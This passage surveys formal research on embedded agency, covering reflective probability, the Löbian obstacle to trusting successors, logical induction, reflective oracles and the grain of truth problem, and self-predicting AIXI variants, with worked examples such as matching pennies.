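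A weaker principle avoids this problem by requiring only that the reasoner's estimate of its own expectation for a quantity equal that expectation. The reasoner may think that it is overestimating or underestimating, as long as the errors balance. On its own, this principle would let the reasoner give the 30% sentence a probability of 0.4 if it thought there was a 40% chance that this probability was 0.25 and a 60% chance that it was 0.5, since these average 0.4. For quantities that the base theory can define and bound, a further argument from Kakutani's theorem shows that a reasoner can satisfy this principle and also be certain that it does. But a reasoner that can be this wrong about its own probability for the 30% sentence lacks a good deal of self-knowledge.

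Even the original principle does not ensure good decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* adapted the five-and-ten problem to show this. Let H be the sentence "my probability for H is below 10%", so that P(H) = 0.1. Act A pays $10 if H is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth $9, while act B pays $5. Yet a reflective assignment can be certain that the agent will take B, leave A an infinitesimal chance, and concentrate that chance on cases where H is true. Given A, the probability of H is then above 0.5, so A appears to be worth less than $5 and the agent takes B. In the earlier problem, the value of an act the agent was certain not to take was an undefined 0/0, whereas infinitesimals make it definite but arbitrary.

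Another commenter, who had met similar cases, replied that the principle does not have to hold within the supposition that the agent takes A. If it did, an accurate picture of the agent's beliefs would show it preferring B, contrary to the supposition. The theorem makes an agent's beliefs about its beliefs accurate, but here the agent needs a sound estimate of what would happen if it acted otherwise.

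### Ranges and in-between truth values

The philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore instead gives up the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which assigns truth values in stages. It starts with sentences that do not mention truth, then moves to sentences about those, and stops when another stage would change nothing. The liar sentence never receives a value, because it would need to have one already. In Campbell-Moore's version, some self-referential sentences have only a range of probabilities. She also uses a truth predicate to restate introspection, the principle that one is certain of one's own probabilities, so that it does not produce a contradiction. This approach avoids false certainties about oneself, but 0.3 is more useful than a range to an agent that has to bet on the 30% sentence.

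*Infinitesimally False* returns to truth itself and allows every degree of truth between 0 and 1, which makes the liar sentence half true. In 1994 the logician Greg Restall found an infinite family of sentences that still has no consistent set of values. Demski and his co-author block Restall's proof by adding infinitesimal degrees of truth. They are unsure whether they have put truth inside the theory or merely built a new hierarchy, in which each theory can express truth only for smaller ones.

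### The Löbian obstacle

Christiano and his colleagues studied self-reference partly because of a problem about trust. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the act is safe, and is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot check the successor's acts in advance, since the successor may be cleverer or may face unforeseen situations. So it has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe.

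If the successor reasons in the same formal system, the agent needs that system to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P it might rely on. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves every such P, including the false ones. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent can safely endorse only a successor with a weaker system, which can endorse only a still weaker one. The same applies to an agent's own future self. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent about to modify itself cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses. The paper proposes letting the new agent think but not act, for instance by restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. This leaves the final decision to reasoning the first agent can check, but gives up much of the benefit of having a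 successor.

Ordinary models of belief face the same obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the logics of knowledge and belief that underlie much of game theory and computer science. In these logics, an agent typically believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it believes them, and believes whatever the logic can prove. These assumptions, together with self-referential sentences, yield Löb's theorem. If the logic also includes the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, the agent believes this about itself. That belief amounts to "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true", so by Löb's theorem the agent believes a contradiction. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this derivation.

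Trusting oneself for no reason doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents that do this tend to be consistent but may put a task off forever, because at each moment they trust themselves to do it later.

Probabilistic reflection looked promising because it lets a system endorse its own probabilities to within an infinitesimal. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* does not claim to have removed the obstacle, which it says would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. The limit-computable version does not meet the first requirement, and an agent that cannot believe its own reflection principle is poorly suited to meet the second.

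### Logical induction and self-trust

All the reasoners so far are logically omniscient, meaning they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. It presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them as it runs. The probabilities are coherent only in the limit, so the algorithm avoids the impossibility result for computable assignments.

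The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The traders are simple programs that look for patterns in the prices, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A daily version of the 30% sentence is "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents". If the price stayed at 25 cents, every day's sentence would be true, and a trader could keep paying 25 cents for shares that pay $1. If it stayed at 35 cents, every day's sentence would be false, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for 35 cents. The price therefore converges to 30 cents. The 2013 assignment is off by only an infinitesimal from the start, while a logical inductor is off by an ordinary amount that shrinks with time. The algorithm doesn't guarantee how good the inductor's early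 beliefs are.

An agent can have accurate beliefs about itself without trusting its future decisions. A property "tiles" if agents that have it see no reason to remove it from themselves or their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They study updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

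In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Any policy that involves self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy that does not, so if payoffs depend only on behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has no later decisions to trust.

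The other version chooses each response separately, so the agent has to rely on choices it has not yet worked out. It can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased, and receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too and gets only $5, so it would have reason to rewrite itself. The main theorem therefore assumes that such problems do not arise, and that each self-modification changes only one response. Under these assumptions, the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, even though it knows the rule its future self will follow but not what that self will do.

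One weakness the paper acknowledges is its assumption that the agent can judge in advance how valuable its future best choice will be, which is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, and the 2013 framework that would make these rigorous is impractical to compute. Logical induction is computable, but an updateless agent acts on its early beliefs, which are close to arbitrary under logical induction.

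Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In January 2026 Demski reported in *Understanding Trust project update* that a follow-up paper no longer treats self-modification as a separate kind of act whose effects are certain. Instead, every act has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. *Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces the chess-move assumption with one that lets the agent misjudge its future choices, provided that the average shortfall disappears as it learns. Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach to the Löbian obstacle because he expects probabilistic results to be strong enough and to need assumptions that are less suspicious. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a plan to extend the question from one reasoner to two. One logical inductor would represent human scientific and philosophical progress and the other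 the progress of AI, and the problem is to determine when the first should trust the second.

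## Reflective oracles and agents that predict one another

A program that models its world may have to model another program that is modelling it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code, as quining allows. If both could predict each other, no outcome would be consistent. If the matcher were going to play heads, the mismatcher would predict this and play tails, but then the matcher would predict that and play tails too.

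The natural way to predict a program is to run it. But if both players try this, the matcher simulates the mismatcher simulating the matcher, and so on forever, so neither ever makes a choice.

Giving both players more computing power does not help them predict each other. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A player with this oracle could predict any ordinary program, but the oracle cannot answer questions about an opponent who also consults it, because that opponent is not an ordinary program. A stronger oracle could answer questions about that opponent, but not about players who consult the stronger oracle.

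Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting the players randomise, so that each plays heads half the time. To do this, it lists the players separately from the rest of the world and stipulates that they choose probabilities. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds.

### An oracle that may answer at random

A reflective oracle takes a program M and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may itself consult the oracle. If P(M) is the probability that M outputs 1, the oracle follows three rules:

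- If P(M) > p, it always answers "above".
- If P(M) < p, it always answers "below".
- If P(M) = p, it may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

The third rule prevents self-reference from causing a contradiction. Suppose M queries whether P(M), its own probability of outputting 1, is above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if the answer is "below". If q is the probability of the answer "above", then P(M) = 1 − q. If P(M) were more than 0.3, q would be 1, which would make P(M) = 0. If P(M) were less than 0.3, q would be 0, which would make P(M) = 1. So P(M) must be exactly 0.3, and q must be 0.7.

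The numbers were the same for the 30% sentence, but there the 70% was the reasoner's uncertainty about an infinitesimal. The reflective oracle replaces that uncertainty with an ordinary random event. Neither of its answers is badly wrong, because 0.3 is on the boundary between them.

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem again. Each input is now a pair of tables. One lists the oracle's chance of answering "above" to each question, and the other lists each program's chance of outputting 1. The permitted outputs are the pairs in which the oracle's chances obey the three rules and each program's chance follows from running it one step further.

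The proof also covers programs that may never stop. For example, if a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can treat P(M) as any single number from 0.2 to 0.5. In effect, it divides the missing probability of 0.3 between the two outputs.

### Choosing an action with one question

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

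(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

E outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is "above" and action 0 if it is "below". For example, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which we can scale to 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent takes the $20. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent loses nothing. An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs, keeping the better one each time.

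The agent queries the oracle once and then acts, so it always halts and other programs can include it in their simulations, which ends the regress. However, E must simulate what would happen if the agent took each action, including the one it will not take. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a correct model of these outcomes. The five-and-ten agent had no such model, so the oracle does not solve that problem.

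In matching pennies, suppose the matcher plays heads with probability m and the mismatcher plays heads with probability n. For the matcher, heads is worth n and tails is worth 1 − n, so its program E outputs 1, for heads, with probability (n − (1 − n) + 1)/2 = n. The matcher therefore asks the oracle whether n is above 1/2. By the same calculation, the mismatcher asks whether m is below 1/2. If n were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads, so the mismatcher would always play tails and n would be 0. If n were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails and n would be 1. So n is 1/2, and m must also be 1/2, since any other value would make n either 0 or 1. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle.

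This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions satisfy its rules. They also showed how to turn certain finite sets of questions into a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers, so a method for solving games can compute those answers.

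For any Nash equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it, so the theory does not predict which equilibrium will occur. Suppose two people each get $10 if they both attend a meeting, $4 for staying at home and nothing for turning up alone. Each person does better by attending if the other attends with a probability above 0.4. Under one reflective oracle both people attend, under another both stay at home, and under a third each attends with probability 0.4. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, suggests using a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle when an agent plays against copies of itself, but had not yet worked out how. Even then, the players would coordinate only because someone had chosen the oracle for them.

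### The grain of truth problem

An agent that cannot read the other players' source code has to learn how they behave by watching them. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player acts optimally given its beliefs and has a prior that contains a grain of truth. This means that the prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others are really using. Outside game theory, this condition is called realizability. It is hard to satisfy because an agent that responds optimally to a set of strategies often has a strategy outside that set.

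Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They consider the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which one its opponent is using, one of these strategies is a best response. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy outside the set. The same problem affects AIXI and the set of all computable strategies, because an agent that responds optimally to every computable strategy is usually not computable itself.

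Leike and colleagues solved the problem with the set of strategies that programs can compute using one fixed reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy. It also includes Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole set, for two reasons:

- *The agent's beliefs are computable with the oracle.* Because the oracle divides up the missing probability of programs that never halt, every program counts as a complete hypothesis. A program with the oracle can then combine all the hypotheses into a single weighted prediction.
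- *So is its best action.* The agent can find it with the one-question method. Without the oracle, an agent that compared ever more precise estimates of two equally good actions would never be sure that they were equal.

They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm builds the oracle in stages. At stage k it has approximate answers to the first k questions, and it checks them by running the relevant programs for k steps. If the answers break the rules, it tries others, backtracking when necessary. There are only finitely many possibilities at each stage, and a reflective oracle is known to exist, so the search eventually settles on a sequence of answers that converges to one, although the algorithm doesn't indicate when this has happened.

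### Unlimited computation

An agent with a reflective oracle can find the output of any program that halts by asking one question, however long the program would take to run, so it never faces the time limits that every real agent must reason under. Demski has called reflective oracles "basically unrealistic" for this setting, although he grants that they offer a way to rescue probability theory for embedded agents. He also wants a theory of how a reasoner finds an equilibrium, whereas the oracle supplies one. He considers logical induction somewhat more realistic because it is computable, but says that it has not yet led to good decisions.

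Fallenstein and colleagues defend the idealisation as a way to find out which of an agent's difficulties come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world. Matching pennies supports this defence, because its contradiction arises even when both players have unlimited computing power. Wyeth adds that the danger of an environment corrupting an agent's source code has little to do with computational limits. He acknowledges the risk of building a "theory of nothing", since every agent inside a computationally bounded universe is itself bounded. One could study what happens as computing power grows without limit, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its environment's.

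In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps "underappreciated" approach to embeddedness. One reason they give is that it is limit-computable, which nobody has shown for AIXI itself. But they consider its unlimited computation a serious limitation, which leaves it unclear how the theory would treat an agent that repeatedly improves itself.

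### Learning to play an equilibrium

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the matcher always repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The mismatcher wins the other third but could win every round by playing the opposite of the matcher's pattern. But under each player's prior, any departure from its routine will very probably lead to zero reward for ever. Since both win some rounds, neither thinks a departure is worth the risk, so neither discovers its mistake.

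Thompson sampling avoids this by making the agents explore. An agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents in a computable game use Thompson sampling, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each agent is playing within that margin of its best response converges to 1. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

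This guarantee compares an agent only with the best it could do from its present situation, so an agent that fell into an inescapable trap while exploring still counts as playing well. It also doesn't require agents to learn what would happen in situations that never arise.

The 2016 paper suggested, but did not fully prove, that ordinary Bayesian agents would reach equilibrium in a known repeated game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and showed that the players need not know that their opponents are Bayesian. Wyeth's announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, describes the 2025 paper as mostly a fuller version of the 2016 one. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds come to play heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian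 agent never expects to gain by randomising.

Earlier impossibility results seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar had shown that a set of strategies cannot meet several reasonable-looking requirements at once. One requirement is that for every randomised strategy, the set contains a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomised one makes with at least some minimum probability. A diagonal argument shows that the reflective set fails this requirement. The set contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so this strategy does the opposite of each of them in at least one round.

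Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, two actions are almost never exactly equal in value, so rational players do not randomise and cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also restore an exact tie by adjusting how it divides the missing probability of programs that never halt, since this affects the players' beliefs. This answers the theorem but makes the players' behaviour depend on a very finely tuned oracle.

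All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The choice of oracle matters because every probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, has a reflective oracle that makes it computable. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent predicting itself and its surroundings, because every computable environment is already in the set and so the world does not have to run on the oracle.

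### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its observations but plans its actions, so it assumes that it will carry out its plans. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms makes it malfunction. If the robot worked like AIXI, it would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicted its own actions could learn from experience that it malfunctions there.

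Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes such predictions. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own strategy. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow its predictions of itself. Catt and colleagues required the agent's strategy to be among those it considered possible, but gave no example of a set of strategies that would ensure this. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the reflective set meets this requirement.

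Researchers have not yet settled whether such an agent learns to act as well as one that plans ahead. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims very well wants to reach a neighbouring island, but once in the water it could choose to sink. A planner jumps in and swims across, but a self-predicting agent that doubts it would choose to swim may stay on the shore and never find out that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with nearly complete trust in itself would act nearly optimally, but later marked the proof as broken.

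Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the agent a single set of beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, so its own actions can be evidence about other agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, but an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice will cooperate. The agent's prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe can be described more briefly if its agents are alike. The agent therefore expects some similarity between itself and others before it has any evidence.

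This cooperation comes from the decision rule as well as the oracle. Fallenstein's agents judge an action only by what it causes, so they would defect against a copy. Philosophers disagree about which rule is rational. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, given a grain of truth, their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. But an agent could still be wrong about what would follow from an action it never takes, because experience corrects only the beliefs that the agents' choices test.

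### Learning from partial models

Predicting actions and observations together can fail without a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. They use the standard universal predictor, Solomonoff induction, which weights programs by their length as AIXI does. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never comes to reliably assign a high probability to the reward matching the action. They do not know whether an agent using this predictor would ever choose such a sequence.

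In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proved that the best predictor in the reflective set does not have this problem. It learns any computable rule about part of a sequence, even if an adversary chooses the rest. This matters for an embedded agent, which may understand some regularity in its world without modeling everything else.

The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the hybrid is also in the reflective set. The predictor's total log loss can therefore exceed the hybrid's by no more than the length of the rule's description plus a constant. The two make identical forecasts where the rule doesn't apply, so the whole difference comes from the places where it does. If the description and the constant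 add up to 20 bits, the predictor can lose at most 20 bits on those places over the entire infinite sequence. A 50% forecast adds 1 bit of loss, so the predictor can make such a forecast there at most 20 times. The argument does not work for the standard predictor, because its forecasts are too hard to compute for the hybrid to be among its hypotheses.

Kusum extends the result to rules that give only a range for each probability, such as "the chance of a 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8". If the rule is true, the predictor's forecasts almost surely converge to the permitted ranges. The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the frequency of 1s on those occasions approaches that range, provided that forecasts near the edges are given less weight. These guarantees limit the predictor's total error but not when the errors occur,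 so it may still make bad forecasts under a rule it has followed well for a long time.
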